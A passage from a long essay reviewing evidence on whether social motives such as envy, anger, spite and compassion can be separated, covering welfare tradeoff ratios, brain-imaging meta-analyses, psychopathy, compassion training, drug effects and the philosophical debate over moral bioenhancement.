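None of the four kinds requires Anna to think that Clare's promotion was unfair, but researchers find it hard to measure envy separately from a sense of unfairness. People feel more hostile towards high achievers whose success seems undeserved. Moncrieff and Lienard point out that this hostility may come from moral judgement rather than envy. They add that envious people have a motive to present their envy as a moral complaint, because others distrust them if they admit to it. A questionnaire could therefore record indignation as envy or the reverse, and either error would make the two look more closely linked than they are.

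One way to address this would be to ask someone with no stake in the promotion. Suppose a colleague who is about to retire thinks Clare's promotion was undeserved and is mildly annoyed about it. He doesn't want the job, so his annoyance isn't envy. If Anna knows the same facts and is much more upset, the difference probably comes from envy or from feeling that she herself was wronged. If she is just as upset when Clare clearly deserved the job, the cause is probably envy.

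### Envy in the scanner and in dementia

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of different types of envy*, combined 13 brain-imaging studies covering 698 participants. They compared people's general tendency to feel envy, envy provoked by comparison with someone better off, and romantic jealousy, which they call "love–envy". Each type was associated with a somewhat different set of brain regions, but the researchers found no significant differences when they compared the types directly, even with a very lenient threshold.

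This is only weak support for treating envy and jealousy together, as Byrnes does. Only four of the studies concerned jealousy, with 89 participants in total, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Some of the studies of general envy measured brain structure or resting activity rather than activity while someone felt envious. Dai and colleagues excluded studies of benign and malicious envy, so their results don't help settle whether those are two emotions.

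In 2017 Hernando Santamaría-García and colleagues published a study of envy and schadenfreude in patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia. This disease damages the frontal and temporal lobes and changes people's personality, often making them impulsive and indifferent to others' feelings. The patients read about other people's good and bad fortune and rated their own reactions. They reported more envy and more schadenfreude than either healthy people or patients with Alzheimer's disease.

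Ramachandran and Jalal had conjectured that frontal damage might abolish envy and leave simpler emotions intact. These patients instead showed more envy. One explanation is that envy doesn't depend on the damaged regions, which normally help people to restrain it. The patients with the highest envy scores also tended to have more trouble inhibiting their responses and understanding other people. Another explanation is that the patients felt no more envy than anyone else but had stopped hiding it.

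The study found only a partial separation between envy and schadenfreude. The disease increased both, but differences in envy were associated with the anatomy of the anterior cingulate cortex, while differences in schadenfreude were associated with the anatomy of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

Loss of empathy is a typical symptom of this dementia, so these cases suggest that envy can survive, and perhaps grow, when compassion declines. Someone who hopes to build a compassionate agent without envy needs evidence that compassion can also survive without envy. A patient who stopped feeling envy after a brain injury but still objected when one stranger cheated another would provide that evidence for adults. A person who objected in the same way but had lacked envy from birth would also be evidence against the idea that a sense of fairness has to develop from envy.

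## Common causes behind different social emotions

If several social motives depend on one quantity in the mind, changing that quantity will change them all. Evolutionary psychologists including John Tooby, Leda Cosmides, Aaron Sell and Daniel Sznycer think that anger, guilt, gratitude, pride and shame all depend on the welfare tradeoff ratio, which is the weight one person gives to another's welfare relative to their own.

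### The weight given to another's welfare

Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues (2008), in *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, give two rules for how a person with weight w treats someone else:

- Help if w × (benefit to the other) > cost to oneself.
- Take if benefit to oneself > w × (cost to the other).

Suppose Anna's w towards Beth is 0.5, and she can give up 3 so that Beth gains 10. Beth's gain is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to Anna, which is more than 3, so she does it. She wouldn't give up 6. By the second rule, she would pass up a gain of 3 that made Beth lose 10, but she would accept a gain of 6.

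If w is 1, Anna cares as much about Beth as about herself, and if it is 0, she doesn't care about Beth at all. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) point out in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* that w can also be negative. Compassion and spite would then be opposite ends of one scale. With a w of −0.5, for example, Anna would pay 3 to make Beth lose 10.

Even so, they might be separable, because a designer with access to w could stop it from falling below zero. If Anna's w is 0.5 towards Beth and −0.2 towards Clare, then with this limit she would still help Beth but would stop accepting losses to harm Clare.

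This is harder if w is only a total. Qi and colleagues describe it as the combined result of several forces, including concern for the other person, social norms and reputation. Suppose Anna's w towards Beth is 0.5, made up of 0.7 for concern and −0.2 for resentment. Removing the resentment raises w to 0.7, but removing the concern lowers it to −0.2, and Anna becomes spiteful towards someone she used to help. We can't tell from a measurement of 0.5 alone whether Anna felt any resentment.

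Qi and colleagues measure w with a slider. In one version, a participant who moves it to position x receives 70 − 11.25x², and the other person receives 50 + 22.5x. The participant's total utility is

70 − 11.25x² + w(50 + 22.5x)

which is highest when x = w, so the position she chooses is her weight. At 0.5, she gives up about 2.8 so that the other person gains 11.25. At −0.5, she gives up the same amount to make the other person lose 11.25. A single response was reliable and predicted an altruistic decision with real consequences. Researchers could use the slider before and after a treatment for anger, for instance, to see whether the treatment also changed how much people cared about others.

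### Silencing anger, or setting the weight to zero

Beth also gives some weight to Anna's welfare, which may differ from the weight Anna gives to Beth's. Three people therefore have six such weights. The emotions differ in whose weight they change, judging by the functions that Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues (2024) list in *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation*.

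| Emotion | What sets it off | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | I gave too little weight to someone I value | Raises my weight on them |
| Gratitude | Someone values me more than I expected | Raises my weight on them |
| Anger | Someone gives me too little weight | Raises their weight on me |
| Pride | I have done something that others value | Raises their weight on me |
| Shame | Others may think less of me | Limits the fall in their weight on me |

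Anger has had the most detailed treatment. Tooby and colleagues imagine that a man ruins your scarf, a loss to you of 4 units of welfare. If he used it to wipe ketchup off his face, he gained only 1, so he can't value your welfare at more than a quarter of his own. If he used it to stop his child's arm bleeding, he gained perhaps 24, and he might have done the same even if he valued your welfare almost six times as much as his own. The harm is the same, but only the first case should make you angry. In experiments that held the harm constant, people were less angry when the offender had expected to gain more.

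Suppose Anna can no longer feel anger, but her weight on Beth's welfare (w) stays at 0.5. Beth has repeated chances to gain 1 by making Anna lose 4. While Beth's weight on Anna's welfare is also 0.5, she refrains, because Anna's loss counts for 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than Beth would gain. If Beth's weight slips to 0.2, Anna's loss counts for 0.8, and Beth goes ahead. Anna's anger would normally have pushed Beth's weight back up. Without it, after ten such occasions Anna has lost 40 and Beth has gained 10.

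If we instead hold Anna's w at zero, she won't give up anything to help Beth, and she will take any gain, however much it harms Beth. Guilt and gratitude have no effect, because they work by raising w, which is now fixed. But Anna's anger depends on the weight Beth gives to Anna's welfare, so Anna still objects when Beth treats her badly.

| | Pays 3 to give Beth 10 | Takes 1 at a cost of 4 to Beth | Gets angry if Beth does this to her |
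|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anger silenced | Yes | No | No |
| w held at zero | No | Yes | Yes |

So even if the theory is right, a person can have either anger or compassion without the other. Other people may take advantage of someone who has lost anger. According to Tooby and colleagues, anger also makes people give less weight to the welfare of someone who refuses to treat them better, so without it Anna might stay generous to Beth for too long. She might be able to protect herself in other ways, since a calm person could decide to do much of what anger is supposed to prompt, such as explaining the harm, asking whether it was deliberate and threatening to stop cooperating.

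Tooby and colleagues also think that each person has two weights for everyone they know. The intrinsic weight guides behaviour in private, and the monitored weight guides it when the other person might find out. Anger raises only the monitored weight. Someone whose intrinsic weights were all zero might still behave well in company. So a test of compassion would have to include choices that the participant believed nobody would discover.

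### Do the emotions share a cause?

Much of the evidence comes from comparing how people rate acts or traits. Sznycer et al. (2016) found that people expected to feel more shame about things for which others would think less of them. The correlation was 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel. Sadness and anxiety, which often accompany shame, did not follow other people's evaluations. Sznycer et al. (2017) tested pride similarly in 2,085 people from 16 countries. Across 25 acts and traits, the average correlation between pride and how much people in the same country valued them was 0.82. For the values of people in other countries, it was 0.75.

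In 2019 Sznycer and Aaron Lukaszewski extended this to several emotions at once, in the United States and India. According to Scrivner and colleagues, six groups of participants rated the same 25 desirable traits and acts. One group rated how positively they would view someone who had each trait. The others rated how proud they would be to have it, how angry if a friend failed to acknowledge it, how grateful if a friend convinced others of it, how guilty if they had harmed someone who had it, and how sad if a neighbour who had it had died. All five emotions tended to be stronger for traits that people valued more. The correlations averaged about 0.7, both within each country and between the two.

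These correlations are high, but they are calculated across traits, not across people. Each one compares 25 average ratings from one group with 25 from another. If one group rated how much they had enjoyed each of 25 films, and another rated how disappointed they would be to miss each one, the averages would probably match closely. That wouldn't show that someone who enjoys films a lot is also easily disappointed. Likewise, the 2019 study doesn't show that a person who is quick to anger is also quick to feel guilt.

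The emotions may also have only information in common. Anna must know that people admire bravery before she can be proud of her own or angry at a friend who overlooks it. She could lose her anger and still know this. The study left out compassion, jealousy and envy, although Scrivner and colleagues expect envy to follow the same values.

How people treat their siblings is better evidence of a common cause. Tooby and colleagues propose that the mind keeps an estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, and that this estimate affects both willingness to help that person and disgust at the thought of sex with them. People who had seen their mother caring for a younger sibling as a baby were very willing to help that sibling and strongly disgusted at the thought of sex with them, however long the two had lived together. For everyone else, both responses increased with the number of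 years they had lived with the sibling as children, and took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. The same pattern held even for step-siblings and adopted siblings, whom the participants knew to be unrelated.

Two such different reactions would be unlikely to depend on the same two cues, combined in the same way, unless they had a common cause. Even with a common cause, someone could presumably lose the disgust and still want to help their sister. A similar test for the welfare tradeoff ratio would be to look for an unusual pattern of causes that affected guilt, gratitude and generosity alike.

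Some emotions that seem similar also differ in their effects. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, participants divided tokens with someone else. They reported about as much guilt as shame, and both emotions predicted how much they gave in compensation, but guilt did so about twice as strongly (coefficients of 0.22 and 0.10). We would expect this if guilt makes a person care more about the victim, while shame mainly protects the person's reputation.

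Compassion may have several sources. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argue that a species may have many "distinct and separable" sets of adaptations for helping others, such as one for relatives and another for partners who return favours. *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs* describes how kinship, fighting ability and value as a partner might combine into a ratio, the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. If so, the ratio would be a single quantity only at the last step before a decision, and someone could lose the tendency to help useful partners but still help their family.

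### Separate systems in the old parts of the brain

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that the basic emotions had separate causes. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), he argued that mammals inherit seven emotional systems, located mostly below the cortex. He called them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. CARE produces nurturing, and PANIC produces the distress of a young animal separated from its mother. Panksepp thought that emotions such as envy, shame and guilt have no systems of their own and develop as the basic systems interact with learning and thought.

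His main evidence was electrical stimulation. Stimulating some parts of a cat's hypothalamus makes it arch its back, hiss and attack, while stimulating others makes it quietly stalk and bite a rat. In young guinea pigs, stimulating other brain sites produces the cries they make when separated from their mothers. Animals will also work to switch on the current at some sites and to switch it off at others, which suggests that the stimulation changes how they feel as well as how they move.

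Stimulating one part of the brain can produce different behaviors. In 1968 Elliot Valenstein and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus of rats, which made some of them eat. When the researchers removed the food and kept stimulating the same site, many of these rats began to drink or gnaw wood, so the current had apparently not activated a system dedicated to eating. In 2014 Hyosang Lee and colleagues used light to activate a single type of cell in the hypothalamus of male mice. Weak stimulation tended to make them mount other mice, and stronger stimulation made them attack. Even a method that targets one type of cell may therefore affect two social motives.

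Stimulation also can't show that one system would work normally without another. A doctor can make a patient's knee jerk by tapping it, but the patient still needs the rest of the nervous system to walk. The best evidence would come from silencing one system, such as CARE, and measuring others, such as PLAY and RAGE, over time.

### Emotions made from general ingredients

The psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kristen Lindquist reject the idea that each emotion has its own inherited circuit. (This is not the Barrett who wrote with Kurzban about modules.) They argue that the brain constructs emotions from ingredients such as bodily sensations, memory, attention and learned concepts, which it also uses for other things. Barrett and Lida add that the same hypotheses can help explain memory, perception and behaviour.

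On the constructionist view, when Anna hears about Clare's promotion, she has an unpleasant feeling and her heart beats faster. What she has learned about promotions and rivals helps determine whether this becomes envy, anger or worry about her own career. There may be no envy circuit to remove. Damping such unpleasant feelings would weaken many other emotions, perhaps including her distress when Clare's father falls ill. But if envy depends partly on learned concepts, Anna might lose it by learning to interpret such events differently. Constructionism therefore gives more reason to doubt that each emotion has separate machinery than to doubt that one emotion can be changed without the others.

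Brain-imaging studies have given both sides some support. In 2010 Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann combined many such studies and found that happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust each had a consistent, distinct pattern of activity. In their own 2012 analysis, Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues found little evidence that any of these emotions had its own dedicated brain region. The amygdala, for instance, responded during several emotions besides fear.

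These results are compatible, because an emotion can have a distinctive pattern of brain activity without having a region of its own. A 2015 analysis by Tor Wager and colleagues, including Barrett, supports this interpretation. A statistical model used activity across the brain to identify which of the same five emotions a study had examined, and it was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-fifth by chance. The patterns extended across several brain networks. None of these analyses compared compassion with spite or envy, so they provide at most an analogy for social motives.

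The two sides may also be explaining different things. Van Heijst et al. (2023) conclude that theories of basic emotions explain emotion, while the theory of constructed emotion explains feeling. If that is right, an animal could have an inherited system for attack even though people's experience of anger depends on learning. A treatment might then change whether a man feels angry without changing whether he hits anyone, or the reverse. According to Sznycer and Cohen (2021), the responses in an emotion, such as feelings and behaviour, occur together in some studies and show little or no connection in others.

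### Does an entangled brain mean entangled motives?

In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that each brain region contributes to many functions, that each function depends on many regions, and that regions work together in combinations that change from moment to moment. If Pessoa is right, motives can't be mapped one-to-one onto brain regions.

This is a serious problem for the claim that a motive has machinery of its own, which was the first of the five senses of separability. It is less of a problem for selective change. Suppose two regions have activity x and y, both equal to 2, and that

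compassion = 2x + y

spite = x + 2y

Both regions contribute to both motives, so silencing either one changes both. But changing the two regions together can do better.

| Change | x | y | Compassion | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| First region silenced | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second region silenced | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| First raised and second silenced | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The last change halves spite without changing compassion. Spite can't fall further unless compassion falls too, because a region's activity can't be negative. So in this example the motives are partly separable, even though neither has its own mechanism.

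In real brains, the regions also affect one another, so silencing the second might change activity in the first, and a combination that worked in one situation could fail in another. Finding the right combination would require a detailed understanding of the network. Surgery or a drug is unlikely to achieve it, but learning might, because it changes many connections at once.

### A dark factor

Differences between people might also reveal common causes. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that many unpleasant traits share one underlying tendency, which they called the dark factor, or D. They defined it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or even seeking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. In four studies with more than 2,500 people, they used questionnaires to measure nine traits, including egoism,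 narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and spitefulness. People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this overlap.

D resembles a low welfare tradeoff ratio (w), which is near zero in someone who disregards harm to others and negative in someone who seeks it. If D is a single cause, reducing it should both reduce spite and raise concern for others.

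But as with mental tests, a general factor can also arise from many causes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how about a century ago. Suppose there are 100 independent causes, such as particular experiences, genes and habits, and each trait depends on a random 50 of them. Two traits will share about 25 causes, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Suppose instead that one cause accounts for half of the variation in every trait, and the rest of the variation is unrelated from one trait to another. The correlation between any two traits is again 0.5. A psychologist who had only the correlations couldn't tell these cases apart.

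If the traits share a single cause, weakening it weakens all of them. If they have many causes, we could greatly reduce spitefulness and leave narcissism alone by removing the 25 or so causes that affect spitefulness but not narcissism. We couldn't separate spitefulness from all eight other traits this way. Each of its 50 causes has only a 1 in 256 chance of affecting none of the others, so probably none of the 50 affects spitefulness alone. When motives have many small causes, it can be possible to separate any two of them, yet almost impossible to change one without changing something else.

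D also has a measurement problem, because all nine scales are questionnaires and some people are more willing than others to admit to being selfish. That difference alone would make the scores rise and fall together.

Anne Böckler, Anita Tusche and Tania Singer found in 2016 that the way good behaviour is measured affects the results. They gave 329 people 14 tasks and questionnaires, including economic games and computer tasks in which participants could help others. They found four factors rather than one general factor. The first reflected altruistic giving, the second the enforcement of norms, for instance by punishing unfairness, and the third strategic generosity, which people show when it benefits them. The fourth reflected people's answers to questionnaires about their own kindness.

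A general factor for selfishness may be compatible with several factors for kindness. There may be many reasons to treat people well, and someone who lacks concern for others may be missing only one of them. Still, these results make it less likely that a single trait determines how people treat one another; someone who would punish a cheat, for example, would not necessarily give money to a stranger.

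### Psychopathy

Psychopathy may be the closest thing we have to a natural experiment in removing compassion. Psychopathic people tend to be callous, manipulative and impulsive, and to feel little remorse. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues showed photographs to psychopathic and other prisoners while measuring their skin conductance. The psychopathic prisoners responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening ones. Blair and colleagues had also found that psychopathic prisoners did as well as others on a test of understanding what people in stories were thinking.

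In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues reported that boys with autism had difficulty working out what others were thinking, but cared about others' feelings about as much as typical boys did. Boys with psychopathic tendencies understood others well but cared less about their feelings. This is a double dissociation between understanding people and caring about them, but it doesn't separate two motives, because understanding is an ability.

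It may be too strong to call psychopaths' understanding "intact". Lindsey Drayton and colleagues reported in 2018 that psychopathic prisoners could take another person's perspective when a task required it, but were less likely than other prisoners to do so automatically. Psychopaths' concern may depend on the situation too. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders' brains while they watched films of hands touching or hurting each other. Their brains responded less than other people's at first, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. Perhaps psychopaths can share another person's feelings but usually aren't inclined to, in which case their low w doesn't mean they have lost the ability.

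Psychopaths differ from other people in more than compassion. Many also show weaker fear, for instance when they learn that a signal predicts a painful event. They seem to differ in affiliation too. In 2017, Elizabeth O'Nions and colleagues found that boys at risk of psychopathy wanted to join in less than other boys did when they heard laughter. In 2014, David Marcus and colleagues reported that people with more psychopathic traits were also more spiteful.

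Some of these differences may occur together only because of how psychologists define psychopathy. The standard checklist has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and researchers in North America usually require a total of at least 30. The items include lack of empathy, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and poor control of anger. Somebody who lacked compassion but was calm, careful and law-abiding would be unlikely to reach 30, so studies of psychopaths would miss people who might show that compassion can be missing without the other differences.

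If the theory of the welfare tradeoff ratio is right, someone with a low w should give little away but still object when others treat them badly. In 2010, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found this combination in prisoners with psychopathy and low anxiety, who gave another player less money than other prisoners did and rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. But in the same year, Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira reported that students with more psychopathic traits rejected fewer unfair offers. The prisoners may have been more impulsive than the students or more used to defending their status. Alternatively, "psychopathy" may cover two conditions, one in which people lose concern for others but keep their anger, and another in which they lose much of both.

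## Changing one motive in people, and arguments that it cannot be done cleanly

Psychopaths differ from other people in so many ways that they reveal little about what would happen if someone lost only their compassion. Deliberate attempts to change a motive, through training or drugs, can be more informative because researchers choose which motive to target and can measure the same people before and after. Philosophers have argued about whether anyone could change one motive without changing others, and about whether anyone should want to. These are separate questions, because whether a motive can be removed alone does not determine whether it is worth keeping.

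### Training compassion

The ReSource project, run by the neuroscientist Tania Singer's group in Germany, trained people in meditation and related exercises for up to nine months. It had three modules of three months each:

- Presence trained attention and awareness of the body.
- Affect trained care, compassion and gratitude, and the acceptance of difficult emotions.
- Perspective trained people to think about their own minds and other people's.

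Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly meetings with a teacher and about 30 minutes of practice a day.

In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) followed 332 adults aged 20 to 55. Two groups of about 80 took all three training modules, starting with Presence and then taking Affect and Perspective in opposite orders. A third group of 81 took only Affect, and 90 people had no training.

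The researchers combined eleven measures into three scores. The altruism score came mostly from tasks such as giving money to a stranger, donating to charity, and using up one's own keys to help another player through a maze. The norm-enforcement score came from games in which participants could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone who had shared too little. The third came from questionnaires in which participants described how kind and helpful they were.

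| Change compared with the untrained group (Cohen's d) | Altruism | Norm enforcement | Self-reported kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Not significant | No effect found | 0.27 |
| Affect | 0.30 | No effect found | 0.40 |
| Perspective | Not significant | No effect found | 0.36 |

An effect of 0.30 is small. A randomly chosen person who had taken Affect would have become more altruistic than a randomly chosen untrained person only about 58 per cent of the time. All three modules made people describe themselves as kinder on questionnaires, but those whose descriptions improved most were no more likely to have become more altruistic (r = −0.02). We would have wrongly concluded from questionnaires alone that all three kinds of training worked.

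Affect seems to have raised altruism without changing norm enforcement, which looks like a selective change, but there are reasons for caution. The module trained gratitude and acceptance as well as compassion, so it was "fat-handed" in Eronen's sense. Affect passed a statistical threshold that two other modules missed, but this doesn't prove that it worked better than they did, because the main analysis compared each module with no training. The group that took Affect straight after Presence also showed no reliable rise in altruism over the nine months, although the effect of Affect did not differ significantly between groups.

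The measure of norm enforcement may also have been too unstable to detect a modest change. Among untrained people, scores at the start and three months later correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.67 for altruism. Everyone punished less as the study went on, perhaps because they had got used to the games.

The two motives may be connected. Trained participants whose altruism rose more tended to reduce their punishing less (r = 0.25). We would expect the opposite if the training had simply raised the weight w that people give to everyone else's welfare. If a stranger has cheated Anna, paying 1 to take 3 from him is worth −1 − 3w to her, so the more she cares about him, the less she should want to do it. Perhaps people who came to care more about others also came to care more about upholding fair treatment. Or perhaps they just came to care less about money, since giving and punishing both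 cost some. The correlation is weak, and the untrained group showed no reliable sign of it, but that group was also much smaller.

Training may be able to separate compassion from empathy. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, distinguishes empathy, which is sharing someone's feeling, from compassion, which is concern for them. She describes an experiment in which people trained first in empathy and then in compassion, and watched distressing videos at each stage. After the empathy training, they felt worse. After the compassion training, their negative feelings returned to their original level, their positive feelings increased, and the videos produced more activity in a different set of brain regions. Because everyone trained in this order, the experiment can't show how compassion training would affect people who had not first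 learned to share others' pain. But it suggests that people can care about someone's suffering without being so distressed by it.

### Paracetamol and antidepressants

People who spend three months practising compassion know what effect their teachers hope for, but in a drug trial researchers can hide who received the drug. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way reported that the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) reduces empathy for other people's physical and social pain. According to *A pill as a quick solution*, 23 per cent of American adults take the drug in any given week.

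*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) relates the finding to the theory that people empathise with a feeling through some of the same brain processes that produce it in themselves. If so, a drug that dulls one's own pain should also dull one's response to other people's. In the 2016 experiments, paracetamol also made blasts of noise less unpleasant to the participants who heard them, and this helped explain statistically its effect on their empathy.

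*A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) reports an experiment in which volunteers took either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo. Those who took paracetamol shared less in other people's pleasure. This extends the earlier finding, but it isn't an independent replication, because the same team ran the experiment and tested a different kind of empathy.

Even if these results hold up, the drug's effect was not selective. It reduced people's own discomfort and their responses to others' pain and pleasure. Its effect on compassion as a motive is less clear, because someone can share less of another person's pain and still want to help. It might also reduce envy, which is a kind of social pain. A trial that measured envy, empathy and helping together would show whether they fall by the same amount.

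Patients take antidepressants for months or years, so these drugs give a better idea of what lasting changes are like. Many patients on SSRIs, the most common kind, report emotional blunting, a general weakening of feeling. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* lists love, affection, fear and anger among the emotions that weaken. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs frequently used in the treatment of bipolar disorders* describes interviews with 38 patients on SSRIs, some of whom had stopped caring about things that used to matter to them and had problems with work or money as a result.

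About 60 per cent of patients on SSRIs or the related SNRIs report emotional blunting, according to *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV*. The paper also mentions a study of 316 patients in which 35 per cent stopped treatment because of blunting. The drugs may not cause all of the blunting, because depression can also deaden feelings. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, says blunting may be a side effect, a benefit of treatment, a remnant of the depression, or some combination of these.

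In the earlier model of attachment and jealousy, blunting of this kind would lower a and b together. If a drug reduced both by 40 per cent, the person who started with an attachment of 4 and a jealousy of 6 would end up with 2.4 and 3.6. A researcher who measured only jealousy might call the treatment a success, but the person would be as jealous relative to her attachment as before.

SSRIs can also have opposite effects on different kinds of social behaviour. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of the SSRI citalopram. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, at least when the harm was vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Crockett and colleagues suggested that the drug had made them more averse to hurting anyone, including people who had treated them unfairly. If so,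 a single change made the volunteers both gentler and easier to exploit, and it isn't obvious whether it made them better people.

### Would weakening a bad emotion make someone better?

Philosophers call attempts to improve people's motives or conduct moral enhancement, and those who use drugs or other biological means for this call it moral bioenhancement. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defends one form of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

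1. Some emotions, which he calls counter-moral, are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. Possible examples are aversion to a racial group and the impulse to violence.
2. Weakening such an emotion would, for some people in some circumstances, leave them with better motives on the whole.
3. Biomedical means of doing this may become available within the next hundred years.
4. It would be permissible for someone to use them if they chose to do so freely and for good reasons.

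Douglas doesn't claim that these emotions can be weakened without changing others. He defines enhancement by comparing all the motives a person would have after the change with all those they would otherwise have had, so a change that weakened one good motive could still count as enhancement if it improved the others enough. He also assumes that the treatment has no side effects apart from the consequences of the psychological changes it is meant to produce. This assumption excludes a drug that reduces aggression and separately causes apathy, but not one that makes a person less willing to defend a friend because it reduces their aggression.

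The philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thinks that losses of this kind are likely. (He is not the Harris who reviewed the jealousy studies.) His main objection has three steps:

1. The traits that lead people to do wrong are also necessary for virtue, and for any moral life at all.
2. We are unlikely ever to have a treatment that weakens a trait only where it leads to wrongdoing.
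3. An attempt to weaken a bad emotion may therefore weaken responses that morality depends on.

Harris calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem. This objection is practical, since he says he would welcome a precise treatment if one appeared.

Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, accepts that some traits should not be removed entirely, even if they can do harm. Too much love for one's family can make a person unfair to everybody else, but a person with none would hardly be better. He doubts that this applies to all traits, because hatred of foreigners does not normally seem to help anyone to be good. He concludes that for many emotions the aim should be to adjust their strength for each person and situation, not to eliminate them. He admits that present methods are blunt, but points out that many medical treatments are too, and that doctors respond by using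 them carefully and trying to make them more precise.

He also admits the history is worrying. In the 1960s the physiologist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain, and provoked sudden rage in a woman who was calmly playing the guitar. Delgado hoped such methods would make people less cruel. Other scientists soon proposed using brain stimulation to suppress civil rights riots, and some later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. These cases show that people with mistaken moral beliefs can misuse a treatment, and such misuse would be just as dangerous if the treatment changed only one motive.

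Whether Harris's second step is true seems to depend on the method. He thinks that racial aversion, unlike an aversion to spiders, probably rests on false beliefs, and that education is the obvious remedy. Douglas replies that treatment can reduce a fear without correcting the beliefs behind it. In systematic desensitisation, for example, a patient meets a series of increasingly spider-like things until spiders no longer frighten her. She presumably still fears falling off a cliff. Learning can therefore change a response to one kind of object without changing the same response to others. A drug that reduced fear in general could not do this, so Harris's objection is much stronger against drugs than against training.

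### Freedom and balance

Harris also argues that we shouldn't make people unable to do wrong even if we could. He takes the argument from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". If people can't choose to do wrong, Harris says, they deserve no credit for doing right.

Weakening a temptation does not make wrongdoing impossible, however. Douglas imagines a judge who grew up among racists and knows that his upbringing still inclines him to sentence black defendants more harshly. If a drug reduced this bias, he could still choose to be unfair, but he would find it easier to be fair. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson argue in *Reply to Commentaries* that a treatment can preserve someone's autonomy while restricting their freedom to do wrong, most plausibly if they freely choose it and it weakens a desire that was itself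 limiting their autonomy. They add that even a treatment that undermines autonomy could sometimes be justified.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have made the most ambitious case for moral enhancement, notably in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that technology is giving ever smaller groups the power to cause catastrophes, and that ordinary sympathy and concern for justice may be too weak to deal with problems such as climate change. They therefore want research into biological ways of strengthening these motives. Harris quotes them as saying that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, which makes it harder for them to answer his worry about freedom by saying that people could choose whether to be treated.

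Agar (2015) replies in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* that biological attempts to improve people's motives significantly would almost inevitably make some of them worse. He thinks good moral judgement depends on a balance between several capacities, and that treatments will strengthen some and not others.

Suppose that a donor can help either one child whose photograph she has seen or ten strangers she knows only as a number. She scores each option as

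score = e × vividness + n × number of people helped

Suppose the child has a vividness of 5 and the ten strangers have a vividness of 1. If e and n are both 1, she helps the strangers, because they score 11 and the child scores 6. If a drug triples her empathy, e, the child scores 16 and the strangers score 13. She now helps one person instead of ten, although she cares about everybody more than before.

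Something like this can happen in real people. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a seriously ill girl and gave them the chance to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed help more. Those the researchers had encouraged to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up.

Harris fears that a treatment aimed at one motive will change others too, while Agar fears that it will leave the others unchanged and that the resulting imbalance will distort people's judgement. Agar's argument works only if motives are at least partly separable, because a drug that strengthened all the capacities in proportion would preserve their balance. In the example, tripling both e and n would leave the donor's choice unchanged.

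Drake (2015), in *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, objects that unusual strength in one capacity need not worsen someone's judgement, since it may just make them good at one aspect of morality. Persson and Savulescu can answer that they want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice together, and aim to make more people like those who are already the most moral. Some people are naturally much more compassionate than average without being poor judges, so greater compassion can't always upset the balance. But these people may also be stronger in other capacities, and then raising compassion alone would not make anyone else like them.

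The results of the ReSource project are mildly reassuring. Participants scored higher on altruism if they were generous to distant acquaintances as well as to close friends, so the rise in scores suggests that the training did not simply make people favour those closest to them. But the effect was small, whereas Agar's warning is about significant improvements, and a much stronger treatment might have a different effect.

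Even a successful treatment might not settle the argument. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes another of Agar's concerns, that researchers don't agree about which mental processes matter to morality. People could accept the same data from Crockett and still disagree about whether the volunteers had become kinder or too weak to stand up to unfairness.

### Resentment and gratitude

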